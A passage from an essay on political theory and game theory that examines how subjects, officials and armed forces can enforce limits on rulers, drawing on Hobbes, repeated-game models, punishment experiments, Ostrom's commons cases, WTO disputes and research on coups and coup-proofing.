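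William also brought a foreign army, so the two groups of subjects did not restrain their king on their own. But James had a large army too, and the desertions left him unable to rely on it. Nothing forced the army to obey him in 1688, which is a practical answer to Hobbes's question about what forces the army.

### Whether resisting is harder than obeying

A follower of Hobbes could accept the model and reply that obeying a ruler is much easier than coordinating against one. The numbers support this. If A gives in, it is sure of 6, whatever B does. If it resists, it ends up with 9 or 5, depending on whether B joins in. Where p is the chance that B will join, A should resist only if

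9p + 5(1 − p) > 6,

which means that p must be above 1/4. B is sure of 8 if it does nothing, and gets 9 or 7 if it resists, so it needs the chance that A will resist to be above 1/2. The group whose property is safe for now therefore needs more confidence than the victim does, and A may give in merely because it suspects that B has doubts.

More generally, let q be B's estimate of the chance that A will resist, F the future loss that B fears, and c the cost of resistance. B will resist only if

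qF > c.

A ruler can change each part of this condition in his favor. Censoring the news and banning meetings lower q, convincing B that it will never be a target lowers F, and punishing protesters more harshly raises c. The ruler can also offer B 1 of the 4 units he takes from A, on condition that B does nothing. B then needs qF to exceed 2, which is impossible when F is 2, because q cannot be more than 1. The ruler still gains 3 units.

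*How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) examines similar behaviour in a mathematical model of political actors. People who break democratic norms do well when those around them withhold punishment. In one version the public endures the harm, while in another it accommodates the norm-breakers in return for short-term security, access to power or favourable policies. A model cannot show how common such bargains are, but it helps to explain why a clear public limit may not be enough. In South Africa, the courts identified the breach twice, and most of the people who could have punished the government at the polls chose not to.

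Needing more groups can make coordination harder. If ten groups must all act together, and one thinks the other nine will decide independently, each with a 90% chance of joining, it should put the chance that all nine join at about 39%. That is too low for a group in B's position to act. Hobbes was right that numbers alone do not make people strong, though this example exaggerates the difficulty, because real rulers usually fall well before everyone has turned against them.

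In the game so far, the ruler's own enforcers always obey. If soldiers can also choose whether to obey, obeying is no longer always safe. A soldier who fires on a crowd while the rest of his regiment changes sides may soon be on trial. Obeying is safe only if enough of the others obey, so the ruler's command over the army is also an equilibrium that depends on what the soldiers expect of one another.

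Whether officials obey may also depend on who they expect to be in power later. Naqvi, Neumärker and Pech (2018), in *Consolidated Democracy, Constitutional Stability, and the Rule of Law*, argue that civil servants and police have reason to refuse unlawful orders if they expect a later, law-abiding government not to enforce its predecessor's unlawful acts. For example, an official who is given a confiscated house for helping with a seizure may lose it after the next election. Officials have this reason to refuse only while they expect lawful government to return fairly soon. If they expect the regime to last for thirty years, the same concern for the future gives them a reason to cooperate.

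Rulers also have to recruit supporters. In *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, the economist Roger Myerson (2008) modelled leaders who are tempted to break expensive promises to past supporters. A leader who can cheat his supporters one at a time will find it hard to recruit any, because they can see that he is likely to cheat them after he wins. Myerson argues that a strong leader therefore needs a court or council where his supporters can jointly judge how he treats them. If he cheats one general, the others find out and may abandon him. In this account, a ruler gains command partly by being accountable to a small group of supporters. That accountability may not protect people outside the group, such as peasants.

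Hobbes can still say that command has practical advantages. People see others obey every day and seldom see them resist, so they have more reason to expect obedience than resistance. A ruler can also tell everyone what to do in a new situation, while people who want to resist must first agree that he has broken a rule and then agree on a response. A written limit reduces this advantage when the breach is obvious, as when a president stays in office after his term ends. It helps much less when the ruler's lawyers can plausibly argue that he has obeyed it.

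These advantages make command easier to sustain, but they do not make it more basic than accountability. A ruler who orders an arrest and a court that orders the ruler to release the prisoner both need people to carry out their orders, and those people act partly on what they expect others to do. Salter (2015), in *Sovereignty as exchange of political property rights*, builds this dependence into his definition of a sovereign as a party to political bargains that do not rely on third-party enforcement. A king and his great lords could all be sovereign in this sense if each kept the bargain because breaking it would leave him worse off. They could hold one another to the terms without a superior, though Hobbes would deny that any of them was truly sovereign.

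The two-group game makes cooperation look easier in one respect: neither group can leave resistance to the other, because it fails unless both take part. If there were five groups and any three could remove the ruler, each would prefer to stay out and let three others bear the burden of resisting. But if three groups stay out, only two remain to resist, and the ruler survives.

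## How members of a group can enforce rules on one another

If any three of five groups could remove a ruler by acting together, the groups face what game theorists call a second-order problem. All five may want the ruler to keep the rules, but each wants the others to do the punishing. For example, a fisherman who cuts a poacher's net loses a morning's work and may make an enemy, while neighbours who stayed at home also get the extra fish.

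Hobbes's solution was to have a sovereign enforce the rules. The main reply to him is mutual enforcement, in which the parties bound by a rule punish one another's breaches without a superior. To keep everyone willing to punish, they can also punish anyone who fails to punish a breach, which is called second-order punishment. This seems to restart the regress, since somebody must then punish those who fail to carry out the second-order punishment.

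### Axelrod's vengeful agents

*An Evolutionary Approach to Norms* (1986), by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, describes a computer simulation in which twenty agents get chances to break a rule. An agent that breaks it gains 3 points, and the other nineteen lose 1 point each. Any agent that sees the breach can give up 2 points to make the offender lose 9. An agent's boldness determines how readily it breaks the rule, and its vengefulness determines how often it punishes breaches. After every four rounds, the most successful agents leave extra copies of themselves and the least successful disappear.

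All the agents would be better off if nobody broke the rule, because each breach does 19 units of harm for a gain of 3. But an agent that leaves the punishing to others avoids losing 2 units each time, so forgiving agents tend to leave more copies. As vengefulness declines, bold agents spread and the rule collapses.

Axelrod then added what he called a metanorm. If an agent saw a breach and did not punish it, any agent that noticed could make it lose 9, and would again lose 2 for doing so. In all five runs of this version, each 100 generations long, the agents ended up keeping the rule.

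But when Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt the model and ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations, the rule usually collapsed in the long run. The agents' only reason to punish is to avoid punishment themselves. Once nearly all of them keep the rule, the few remaining breaches are hard to see, so an agent that lets one pass is rarely caught. Forgiving agents then do slightly better, and vengefulness declines until bold agents can break the rule freely. Raising the gain from a breach from 3 to 10 made the rule more durable, because more frequent breaches exposed the agents that failed to punish.

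Axelrod's penalties were also extreme. An agent could gain 3 in a round by breaking the rule but lose as much as 3,078 by failing to punish others. When Galan and Izquierdo divided both the penalty for not punishing and what an agent lost by imposing it by ten, the rule collapsed quickly. They thought the smaller numbers were more realistic, since people may grumble at a colleague who comes late to a meeting but seldom at everyone who failed to complain.

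The model also avoids the regress by assumption. Each agent has a single level of vengefulness, which determines how it treats both offenders and those who ignore them. No agent can punish the first group and spare the second, so no further threat is needed to prevent that. Real people can easily punish one group and spare the other.

Other models are more encouraging. Boyd, Gintis and colleagues (2003), in *The evolution of altruistic punishment*, found that punishment that disadvantages the punisher can evolve even in large groups. This is because cooperators give up the same amount however many others cooperate, while punishers give up very little when there is almost nobody to punish. Hauert, Traulsen and colleagues (2007), in *Via Freedom to Coercion*, regard the stability of established punishment as easier to explain than its origin. In their model, punishment can start if people are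 free to stay out of the joint project. When breaches are rare, then, being a punisher may take little sacrifice, but it may also be easy for people to stop being punishers without anyone noticing.

### How the chain of threats can end

Game theorists met the regress in repeated games, in which the same players face the same choices many times. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, explain that a threat of punishment is credible only if the punishers have a reason to carry it out. One reason is that others will punish them if they do not. This produces "an infinite sequence of potential punishments", each enforcing the one before. The punishments may have to become more severe at every step, which can be impossible if players care less about the future than the present.

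Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, showed that a short list of plans can replace the infinite sequence. A group of n players needs only n + 1 plans, one for normal times and one for punishing each player. If a player departs from whatever plan is in force, the group starts that player's punishment from the beginning, whether he broke the original rule, refused to punish somebody else or resisted his own punishment. Abreu proved that these simple plans can sustain any course of play that more complicated threats can sustain in equilibrium.

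Suppose that Anna, Ben and Carl share a harbour and have agreed to limit their catches. They need four plans, one for keeping to the limits and one for punishing each of them. If Anna takes too many fish, Ben and Carl keep her out of the harbour for ten days. On the third day Ben accepts a bribe and lets her land a catch. Anna's punishment then ends, and she and Carl keep Ben out for ten days instead. If Ben sneaks in on the ninth day, his ten days start again.

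Three barons of equal force can restrain one another only if two of them will act when the third breaks a rule. Abreu's plans can give them a reason to act, because a baron who refuses becomes the next target. Fudenberg and Maskin's proof for larger groups also uses rewards, so that players who carry out a punishment do better afterwards than if they had refused.

In his Nobel lecture *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), the economist Leonid Hurwicz approached the regress through the Roman poet Juvenal's question about who would guard the men set to guard wives. He described three guards in a circle. Guard 1 watches a treasure and guard 3, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. Three guards are enough for each to be watched without anyone at the top.

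Hurwicz added that the circle works if watching somebody makes him honest. That is a large assumption, because the three guards could agree to share the treasure. Abreu's plans have a similar weakness. They ensure that no player gains by departing from the plan alone, but two or three players might still gain by departing together.

Hurwicz was also unwilling to call an equilibrium self-enforcing merely because nobody gains by changing strategy, since the usual analysis considers only the moves that the rules allow. In what he called the "true game", players can also make illegal moves, such as bribing the referee, and enforcement succeeds when these are less attractive than the legal ones. He thought this often happened. Some enforcement needs no guards, such as spikes in a car park that slash the tyres of anyone leaving by the wrong exit. Voters can dismiss supervisors who tolerate corruption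 among their staff. In one agency where bribes went up the hierarchy, senior judicial officials set up a sting, which helped their careers and protected them from blame.

He also believed in "intervenors", people with the power to discourage corruption and enough honesty not to take part in it. They end the regress because nobody has to threaten them. Perhaps a few such people are enough to start a circle of enforcement, but a group that depends on them must be able to recognise them and put them in the right positions.

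### When punishing pays

The basic calculation is simple. Suppose that a member who punishes when she should pays a cost c once and stays in good standing, which is worth b to her in every later round. If she shirks, she saves c but loses b in every later round. She gives the next round a weight δ between 0 and 1, the round after that a weight of δ², and so on. Her good standing is then worth

δb + δ²b + δ³b + … = δb/(1 − δ),

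so punishing pays if

c ≤ δb/(1 − δ).

With c = 3 and b = 1, δ must be at least 0.75. This weight depends on both the member's patience and how likely the group is to survive. Even a perfectly patient member has a δ of only 0.75 if she thinks the group has a one in four chance of breaking up after each round.

The condition fails in a round that everyone knows to be the last, because good standing then brings no further benefit. If nobody will punish in the last round, the threat of losing good standing there cannot motivate anyone in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin note that in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a fixed end, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect throughout. They also note that people in experiments often cooperate anyway when the game is long. One explanation is that each player thinks the other might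 be slightly irrational, and can gain by encouraging the other to believe the same of him.

The formula assumes that others always notice when a member shirks. If they notice with probability s, she risks only that fraction of her future benefits, and punishing pays if

c ≤ sδb/(1 − δ).

The table shows how often others must notice when c = 3 and b = 1.

| Weight on the next round (δ) | Value of good standing | Chance of being noticed needed |
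|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3 | 100% |
| 0.90 | 9 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 16% |

Patient members can therefore enforce rules even when monitoring is quite poor, but any gap in monitoring ends enforcement in a group that only just met the original condition. Breaches that are hard to see are harder to punish, and so are the members who let them pass, because they can plausibly claim they never saw them.

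The formula also assumes that the group can take away a member's benefits without hurting itself. Suppose five villages share an irrigation system worth 1 to each of them per season, and one village owns the only pump. If the other four cut that village off, each of them gets only 0.2, so they would do better to overlook a breach that takes 0.5 from each and leaves them with 0.5. The pump's owner can take up to 0.8 from each of the others every season before permanent exclusion becomes worthwhile for them. A short exclusion might still work if it brought the owner back into line, but the owner can probably hold out longer. A country that makes a computer chip nobody else can make would have the same advantage.

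### Experiments on punishment

Most experiments on this subject use a public goods game. Each player receives some money and chooses how much to put into a common pool, which the experimenter increases and shares among the group. The group as a whole earns the most if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by keeping their own money and taking a share of what the others put in.

In an early experiment, the social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi (1986) put people into groups of four and let them pay into a separate punishment fund. He used the fund to take money from whoever had contributed least to the group. Contributions rose, especially when each unit in the fund took more than one unit from the lowest contributor. Players who scored low on a questionnaire about trust contributed less when there was no punishment, but they paid more into the punishment fund. They seem to have been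 willing to cooperate as long as something made the others cooperate too.

The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter (2000) had groups of four play ten rounds of a game with punishment and ten without. Each player received 20 tokens per round, and each token a player contributed paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, including the contributor. In the rounds with punishment, players could pay to reduce one another's earnings after seeing the contributions. In groups whose membership stayed the same, 53% of players contributed nothing in the final round without punishment, while 82.5% contributed everything in the final round with it.

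These players had no later rounds in which to earn back the cost of punishing, so the inequality underestimates how willing some people are to punish. When Fehr and Gächter reshuffled the groups every round, people also punished, and contributions rose. Many people apparently dislike free riders enough to pay to hurt them. Such people resemble Hurwicz's intervenors, although their motive may be anger more than honesty.

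Angry offenders can also retaliate. Nikos Nikiforakis (2008) added a stage in which players could punish those who had punished them, and they did so in response to about a quarter of all punishments. Cooperative players became less willing to punish, contributions collapsed, and groups earned less than in a version with no punishment. If a punisher gives up 3 to punish and has a one in four chance of losing another 4 to retaliation, the expected loss rises from 3 to 4. With b = 1, δ must then be at least 0.8.

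Abreu's plans would treat retaliation as another breach, but that requires the group to agree about who is punishing and who is retaliating. The players in Nikiforakis's experiment could not discuss it. Elinor Ostrom, James Walker and Roy Gardner (1992) let groups of eight talk and choose their own fines for taking too much from a shared resource. Groups that agreed on both a plan and a system of fines earned about 90% of the maximum, even after paying for the fines. Groups that could fine but not talk did much worse. Their paper, *Covenants with and without a Sword*, takes its title from Hobbes's claim that agreements are worthless without force. Hurwicz cites it for the view that a group's members can provide the force themselves.

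A group can also appoint one person to punish, which settles whose job it is. In the experiment in *Constraining Free Riding in Public Goods Games*, groups in which only one person could punish cooperated as much as groups in which everybody could, and made larger profits. A sole punisher cannot leave the job to others, and several people do not pay to punish the same offence.

### The choice of a central punisher

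*An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012) describes an experiment in which people chose between punishing offenders themselves and paying for a central punisher. In each round, players in groups of five could take a guaranteed €0.40 and stay out, or join a game and choose whether to contribute €0.50. The experimenters multiplied the contributions by 3.1 and shared them among those who had joined.

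Players could punish in either of two ways. Under peer punishment, they waited to see who had not contributed, then paid €0.50 for each person they punished, who lost €1. Under pool punishment, they paid €0.50 to the "police" before knowing whether anybody would break the rule. Each person who did not contribute then lost €1 for every player who had paid. After ten rounds, the experimenters introduced second-order punishment, so that people who contributed but did not punish also faced fines.

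Before this change, players used both methods fairly little, and pool punishment only slightly more than peer punishment. Afterwards, pool punishment became the main method. In the eight groups that had both methods available, a majority paid for the police in 87.5% of the last ten rounds on average. Three or more players in a group never used peer punishment in the same round.

This stability lowered earnings. When all five players contribute, each earns €1.05 per round if nobody pays for punishment, but only €0.55 if everyone also pays for the police, even when there is nobody to punish. Traulsen and colleagues found that second-order punishment reduced earnings by about a third in the groups that had only pool punishment. Yet no player could earn more by opting out alone. A player who contributed but refused to pay for the police while the other four paid would lose €4 in fines, leaving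 him with a loss of €2.95 for the round. Staying out would earn him only €0.40.

This result gives Hobbes some support. People who could have relied on punishing one another chose to pay in advance for a central punisher, and accepted lower earnings to keep it. Traulsen and colleagues compare the result to Hobbes's central authority, whose purpose is to prevent the worst for everybody, not to achieve the best. So even where mutual enforcement is possible, people who have a choice may prefer a central enforcer.

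But the police that the players chose were a rule for calculating fines, not a sovereign. They could not keep the money, spare a friend or order a player to do anything else. The players had to fund them again in every round, and kept doing so because they feared the fines that other players' payments would fund. The result therefore supports Hobbes's view that central punishment is useful, but the experiment did not test whether the punisher would stay within its job. The word "prefer" in the title is also a little strong, since pool punishment became dominant only once refusing to pay for it had become expensive.

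### A judge without soldiers

Medieval merchants traded with strangers from places whose courts they could not rely on. Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast (1990) argued that private judges could make such trade safe without any power to seize goods or arrest anyone. Their model describes a judge who keeps a record of unpaid judgments. Before a deal, a merchant can pay the judge to check whether his trading partner has any. If the partner then cheats him, he can pay the judge to hear the case and award damages. If the cheat does not pay the damages, the judgment goes on the record and other merchants will no longer deal with him honestly.

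The judge only tells the merchants whom to punish, and they carry out the punishment themselves. The system also solves the second-order problem, because the judge hears complaints only from merchants who checked the record before trading. A merchant who skips the check to save the fee loses this protection, so each has his own reason to find out whom the others have condemned. The condition for paying damages has the same form as the condition for punishing. A merchant who owes c pays if access to future trade is worth more than c to him, so one who is about to retire may not pay.

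The judge could become corrupt, for instance by demanding money to keep a false judgment off the record. Milgrom, North and Weingast found conditions under which the merchants would keep the judge honest as well, because they would stop paying for a record they no longer trusted.

Real merchants may not have relied on such judges. The model's main example is the trade fairs of Champagne, in what is now north-eastern France. The historians Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie (2012) argue that the counts of Champagne provided the courts there and that their officials enforced contracts. The fairs declined after Champagne passed to the French crown in 1285, partly, they argue, because the kings put their wars and revenues ahead of the merchants' security. If Edwards and Ogilvie are right, the fairs better illustrate how a ruler can help trade than how trade can work without one. The model would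 then lose its best-known case, though it would still show that a judge without force is possible.

### Monitors on the commons

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom collected cases in which people had managed shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems themselves, some for centuries. She found that the arrangements that lasted had several features in common. The users, or people who answered to them, watched for breaches of the rules. Penalties were usually small for a first offence and increased if the person offended again.

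In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule recorded in 1517 forbade anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than he could feed over the winter. A local official fined those who broke the rule and kept half of each fine, which gave him a reason to enforce it. Extra cows were also hard to hide. The villagers who used the pasture met every year to choose their officials, so they could replace one who neglected the job.

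Irrigation farmers in eastern Spain had another easy method. Where they took water in turns, the farmer who was next had every reason to watch the one finishing his turn. Watching took him almost no effort, since he was already waiting by the canal. Ostrom also described fishermen at Alanya, in Turkey, who drew lots for fishing sites and moved to the next site each day. Anyone who took a better site than his own would meet the person entitled to it.

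These arrangements make c small and s large, which may explain much of their success. They fail when the offenders are outsiders who do not depend on the group. At Bodrum, also in Turkey, larger trawlers moved into waters that small boats had used. The small-boat fishermen had no benefit to withhold from the trawler owners, and they could not get the authorities to enforce the limits on where trawlers could fish. The local cooperative eventually broke up.

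The successful villages were also subject to a state. One of Ostrom's conditions was that higher authorities should at least let the users make their own rules. A Törbel farmer who burned down the official's house would have faced punishment by the state as well as a fine from his neighbours. Her cases therefore show that a group can enforce its rules without a superior managing it from day to day, but they cannot show that it could do so if no stronger authority existed.

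### Exclusion among states

States come closer to having nobody above them. *Outcasting*, by the legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro (2011), argues that law can work without police, by denying those who break it the benefits of cooperation. This was a reply to the old complaint that international law is not really law because nobody polices it. Its examples include medieval Iceland, which had courts but no executive to carry out their judgments, and the medieval Church, which could excommunicate people. Similarly, the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with non-member countries in the chemicals it covers.

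The World Trade Organization (WTO) uses a version of this. If a country breaks the trade rules and will not stop, the WTO can authorise the injured countries to withdraw trade benefits of similar value. In 2002 the United States imposed tariffs on imported steel, and the WTO ruled against them. The European Union prepared to retaliate with tariffs on about $2.2 billion of American goods, and President George W. Bush withdrew the steel tariffs in December 2003.

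Antigua and Barbuda also won a case against the United States, over restrictions on online gambling. Raising tariffs on American goods would probably have hurt Antigua more than the United States, so Antigua asked to suspend protection for American copyrights and other intellectual property. In 2007 an arbitrator allowed it to suspend obligations worth $21 million a year, and the United States kept its restrictions. The rules and the court were the same, but exclusion from Antigua's market mattered very little to an economy the size of America's.

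A powerful member can also attack the procedure. The United States objected to how the WTO's Appellate Body interpreted the rules and blocked the appointment of new members, so by December 2019 the body had too few members to hear appeals. A country that loses a case can now keep the ruling from becoming binding by appealing to a body that cannot sit, unless both sides have agreed to another procedure. The other WTO members could have excluded the United States from the system, but they would have lost their largest customer. Outcasting also does little where the benefit is hard to withhold. For example, if a government tortures its own citizens, other governments cannot usefully respond by torturing theirs.

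### Enforcing a bad rule

Abreu's plans punish any departure from what the group was doing before, even if the rule is a bad one. In *Punishment allows the evolution of cooperation (or anything else) in sizable groups*, Boyd and Richerson (1992) modelled people who follow a rule, punish those who break it and punish those who fail to punish. If the penalties are heavy enough, such people can keep any costly behaviour going, whether or not it benefits the group. Each of them may privately want the rule to disappear and still enforce it for fear that the others will punish them.

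Economists reached a similar result for repeated games. Benoît and Krishna (1996) write that when the future matters enough to the players, the set of possible equilibrium outcomes is usually "essentially unrestricted". The one restriction, which Fudenberg and Maskin state precisely, is that no outcome can leave a player with less than he could secure for himself whatever the others did. This protects a player who can leave and live well alone, but gives almost no protection to one whom the others can ruin.

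Companies that fix prices hold one another to the agreement with no superior above them, and their customers pay the higher prices. If one firm cuts its price, the others can start a price war and then return to the high price. *A note on Abreu (1986)* (2005), a blog post about an earlier paper by Abreu, explains that how far firms can collude depends on how severe a punishment they can credibly threaten for breaking the agreement.

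The White Citizens' Councils of the American South used the same method to enforce racial segregation. After the Supreme Court ruled against segregated schools in 1954, the councils organised economic pressure on Black families who petitioned for their children to attend white schools, and many of the petitioners lost jobs or credit. White people who refused to take part risked losing customers and friends. Some shopkeepers may have disliked the policy, but one who opposed it alone could lose his business without changing anything.

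## When power to enforce becomes power to rule

The White Citizens' Councils held no public office, but many shopkeepers obeyed them because white customers could take their trade elsewhere for any reason they liked. Hobbes's argument holds only if every enforcer's power is similarly open-ended. A party that can hold a ruler to one limit commands him if it can use the same power to get other things from him. But if its power works only against breaches of the limit, it can check the ruler without becoming a new ruler itself.

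### From a threat to a command

Suppose a health inspector can close a restaurant for a day whenever he likes. A closure costs the owner 10 in lost sales and spoiled food, and costs the inspector 1 in paperwork. He can use the threat of closure to make her clean the kitchen, but also to make her give him free dinners, hire his nephew or take a political poster out of the window. She is better off agreeing to any demand that costs her less than 10, so he can command her within that limit.

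This works only if she believes the threat. Once she has refused, closing the restaurant leaves the inspector worse off by 1. If they will never deal with each other again, he has no selfish reason to go through with it, and an owner who realises this can ignore him.

Repeated dealings change this. Suppose the owner will give the inspector dinners worth 2 a month for as long as she fears him. Closing her restaurant once then costs him 1 and preserves 2 in every later month. By the same calculation as for punishing within a group, closing it is worthwhile if he values next month at least a third as much as this one, so even a rather impatient inspector would carry out the threat. If he inspects twenty restaurants, he has a further reason to, because the other nineteen owners will hear about it.

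The owner also has to believe that giving in will help. Let p be the chance of a closure if she refuses and r the chance if she agrees. She should agree to a demand that costs her x only if x + 10r < 10p, or

x < 10(p − r).

If the owner is sure that the inspector will close her restaurant when she refuses and leave it alone when she agrees, she will accept any cost below 10. If she thinks the chance of closure is 70% when she refuses and 30% when she agrees, she will accept only a cost below 4. An inspector who breaks his promises therefore loses leverage, just like one who never carries out his threats. He also has less leverage if he can use the sanction only once. If he could take away her licence for good, at a total cost to her of 10, she should refuse to pay 2 a month if she expects the payments to last a year.

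### What removes the leverage

The inspector's leverage over the owner depends on p − r, the difference her answer makes to the chance of a closure. If a sanction is equally likely whatever she says, it gives him no leverage, however severe it is.

A rule can make closure equally likely whether or not a restaurant owner does what the inspector wants. Suppose the law requires the inspector to close any restaurant whose refrigerator is warmer than 8°C, and forbids him to close any other. An owner with a cold refrigerator stays open whether or not she hires the inspector's nephew, and an owner with a warm one has to close either way. The inspector can enforce the rule but cannot use the threat of closure to get anything else. Both parts of the law are necessary. If he may overlook a warm refrigerator, he can demand favors from everyone who has one. And if there are hundreds of vague rules, so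 that nearly every owner has broken one, the right to overlook breaches gives him almost as much power as the right to close restaurants at will.

It also helps if a separate body, such as a tribunal, must find a breach before the inspector can act. This protects an owner who has done nothing wrong, if the tribunal is honest and does not simply take the inspector's word. It gives less protection to an owner who has broken a rule, because the inspector can still offer not to bring the case. He could not sell that favour if customers and kitchen staff could also bring cases.

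Some sanctions let an enforcer stop an activity but not take control of it. A health inspector can shut a kitchen but cannot run it himself. Even so, the threat to stop something is often enough to change it. American presidents cannot amend a bill, but they often get Congress to rewrite one by threatening a veto. If the target refuses to give in, the enforcer can still only stop the activity. That limit gives the target little protection against demands if the enforcer can use the sanction at will and loses little by doing so.

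Finally, the target may have alternatives. If the owner could move to the next town at a cost of 3, she would refuse any demand that cost her more. *Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action* (Ingham and Lovett 2019) applies the same reasoning to an employer who threatens to fire a worker unless she dresses a certain way. In a perfectly competitive labour market, she would take an equally good job elsewhere, so the threat would be empty. Real workers have to search for jobs and may find few employers in their area, which gives employers some power over them. Ingham and Lovett suggest that public provision for basic needs can reduce this power by limiting how much a worker can lose.

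The power to enforce implies command only when the enforcer has enough discretion and the target has no better alternative. Hobbes would ask who makes the inspector follow his own rules. In an ordinary town, a much stronger state does, but when the enforcer is the army, no state is much stronger than the enforcer.

### A guard strong enough to seize the state

A state needs armed forces strong enough to protect it, but forces that strong can also take it over. The political scientist Peter Feaver (1996) treated this as the central problem of relations between soldiers and civilians. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev 2015) cites research finding that coups caused more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002.

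McMahon and Slantchev dispute the usual account that strong enemies make coups more likely by forcing a ruler to build a strong army. They point out that a general who seizes power inherits the enemy as well. After soldiers overthrew Mali's president in March 2012, for instance, the state still had to deal with the Tuareg rebellion he had been fighting.

In their model, a ruler decides how strong to make her general, who then either stays loyal or attempts a coup. Whoever is in power afterwards faces an outside enemy. Each side's chance of winning a fight is its share of the two sides' combined strength. Several numbers in the example below come from their graphs. Ruling is worth 1 to the general, serving a ruler who survives is worth 0.25, and defeat is worth nothing. Attempting a coup lowers his payoff by 0.3, and the ruler's own guards have a strength of 1.

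If the general has a strength of 4 and the enemy a strength of 1, he has a 4/5 chance of beating the guards and then a 4/5 chance of beating the enemy. A coup is therefore worth 4/5 × 4/5 − 0.3 = 0.34 to him, while loyalty is worth 4/5 × 0.25 = 0.20.

| General's strength | Enemy's strength | Value of loyalty | Value of a coup | Chance that a loyal general beats the enemy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 80% |
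| 4 | 4 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 67% |
| 2 | 4 | 0.08 | −0.08 | 33% |

The strong general rebels when the enemy is weak and stays loyal when it is strong. A ruler who knows that the enemy is weak can prevent a coup by cutting the general's strength to 2, although this also weakens her defences. She is in real danger when she does not know how strong the enemy is. If she prepares for a strong enemy and it turns out to be weak, the general will rebel, and if she prepares for a weak one and it turns out to be strong, she will probably lose the war. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that the risk of a coup comes from uncertainty about the threat, not from the threat itself. The uncertainty is hard to remove because the general usually knows more about the enemy than the ruler does and may want a larger budget.

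There is some evidence that war protects rulers. *When War Helps Civil–military Relations* (Talmadge and Piplani, 2016) found that the risk of a coup falls during long wars between states. It argues that such wars close off many of the ways elites plot and carry out coups.

The model improves on the usual account, but it does not show that an army can be a mere enforcer. The ruler is safe from a general she understands because she controls his resources, and a general with his own income would be harder to restrain. The general in the model can only rebel or obey. He cannot make demands, whereas the inspector got his dinners by threatening a closure that he seldom had to carry out. McMahon and Slantchev cite the political scientist Milan Svolik, who argues that real armies use their power this way to get favourable policies.

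An army can also harm a ruler by doing nothing. Paine argues in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime, and so have little reason to save the ruler from a popular uprising. The absence of coups is therefore weak evidence that civilians are in charge, since ministers may have learned not to refuse the generals anything important.

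### Rival armed forces

Many rulers have tried to protect themselves by dividing their armed forces. They set up presidential guards, militarised police or militias outside the army's chain of command, which political scientists call counterbalancing. This practice is a useful test of whether dividing force prevents any one armed body from taking over, although rulers do it to stay in power rather than to become accountable.

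The political scientist Erica De Bruin used more than 2,200 documents, memoirs, news reports and other sources to build a dataset of security forces in 110 countries over fifty years (*6+1 Questions*, 2021). Her *Preventing Coups d’état* (2018) reports that counterbalancing makes coup attempts less likely to succeed but no less common. It also reports that the risk of an attempt rises in the year after a new rival force is created. Nearly half of all coup attempts succeed, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, a review of her later book.

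De Bruin also closely examined sixteen coup attempts, twelve of which failed. She found that rival forces helped stop coups more by giving some soldiers a reason to fight back than by making it harder for plotters to coordinate. Members of the presidential guard, for example, have their own positions to defend, because a new military government may well demote or disband them.

The increase in attempts is harder to interpret. De Bruin thinks soldiers resent new rivals and sometimes rebel because of them. But rulers who already expect a coup are also more likely to create a rival force, and she acknowledges her data cannot rule out this explanation. The kind of force may matter too. Kwame Nkrumah set up a presidential guard in Ghana and Modibo Keita a militia in Mali, and soldiers overthrew both men. Siaka Stevens in Sierra Leone and Fidel Castro in Cuba created paramilitary police and stayed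 in power. In the full dataset, an attempt was more likely in the year after a ruler created a militia or an intelligence service. Creating a presidential guard or militarised police had no statistically significant relationship with attempts.

Other researchers disagree about how much these measures achieve. Powell (2012), in *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, found that the measures reduce both coup attempts and successes. Albrecht, in *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, found that coups in the Middle East and North Africa became less frequent between 1950 and 2013, but a ruler's risk of falling to one during his time in office stayed the same, even where he had taken precautions.

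Dividing the armed forces can also make a failed bargain much bloodier. De Bruin found that coup attempts are more likely to turn into civil wars when the army has an armed rival. She contrasts a bloodless coup in the Dominican Republic in 1963 with an attempt two years later that led to a civil war. Her finding gives some support to Hobbes, who thought that divided power led to fighting.

He was wrong, though, if he thought one armed body must always be able to overpower the rest. Rival forces do seem to stop some takeovers, but they don't necessarily stop abuse. Counterbalancing affected the outcome of coup attempts against Daniel arap Moi in Kenya, Hassan II in Morocco and Manuel Noriega in Panama, and none of these rulers was very accountable to his subjects. Each force checked the others, while the ruler remained free to use any of them against the public.

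### The coalition that could restrain anyone

Even when power is divided so well that no single party can take over, several parties together still can. Any two of three equally strong barons can punish the third for breaking a rule, but they can also rob him when he has kept it.

*The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) raises this problem for the republican theory of freedom that the philosopher Philip Pettit has defended since the 1990s. Republicans like Pettit think a person is unfree if someone else has unchecked power to interfere with her choices, even if that power goes unused, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. People need a state to protect them from private masters, but a state strong enough to do this could become a master itself. Pettit's answer, in *On the People's Terms* (2012), is that the state's coercion does not dominate citizens if they share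 control over it equally.

Simpson replies that citizens can control a government only if they are strong enough to resist it. If they are that strong, they can also dominate any individual among them. Pettit's solution would then free each citizen from the government by putting her at the mercy of everyone else. Republicans cannot easily answer that her neighbours are unlikely to combine against her, because they say that a slave is unfree however unlikely his master is to hurt him.

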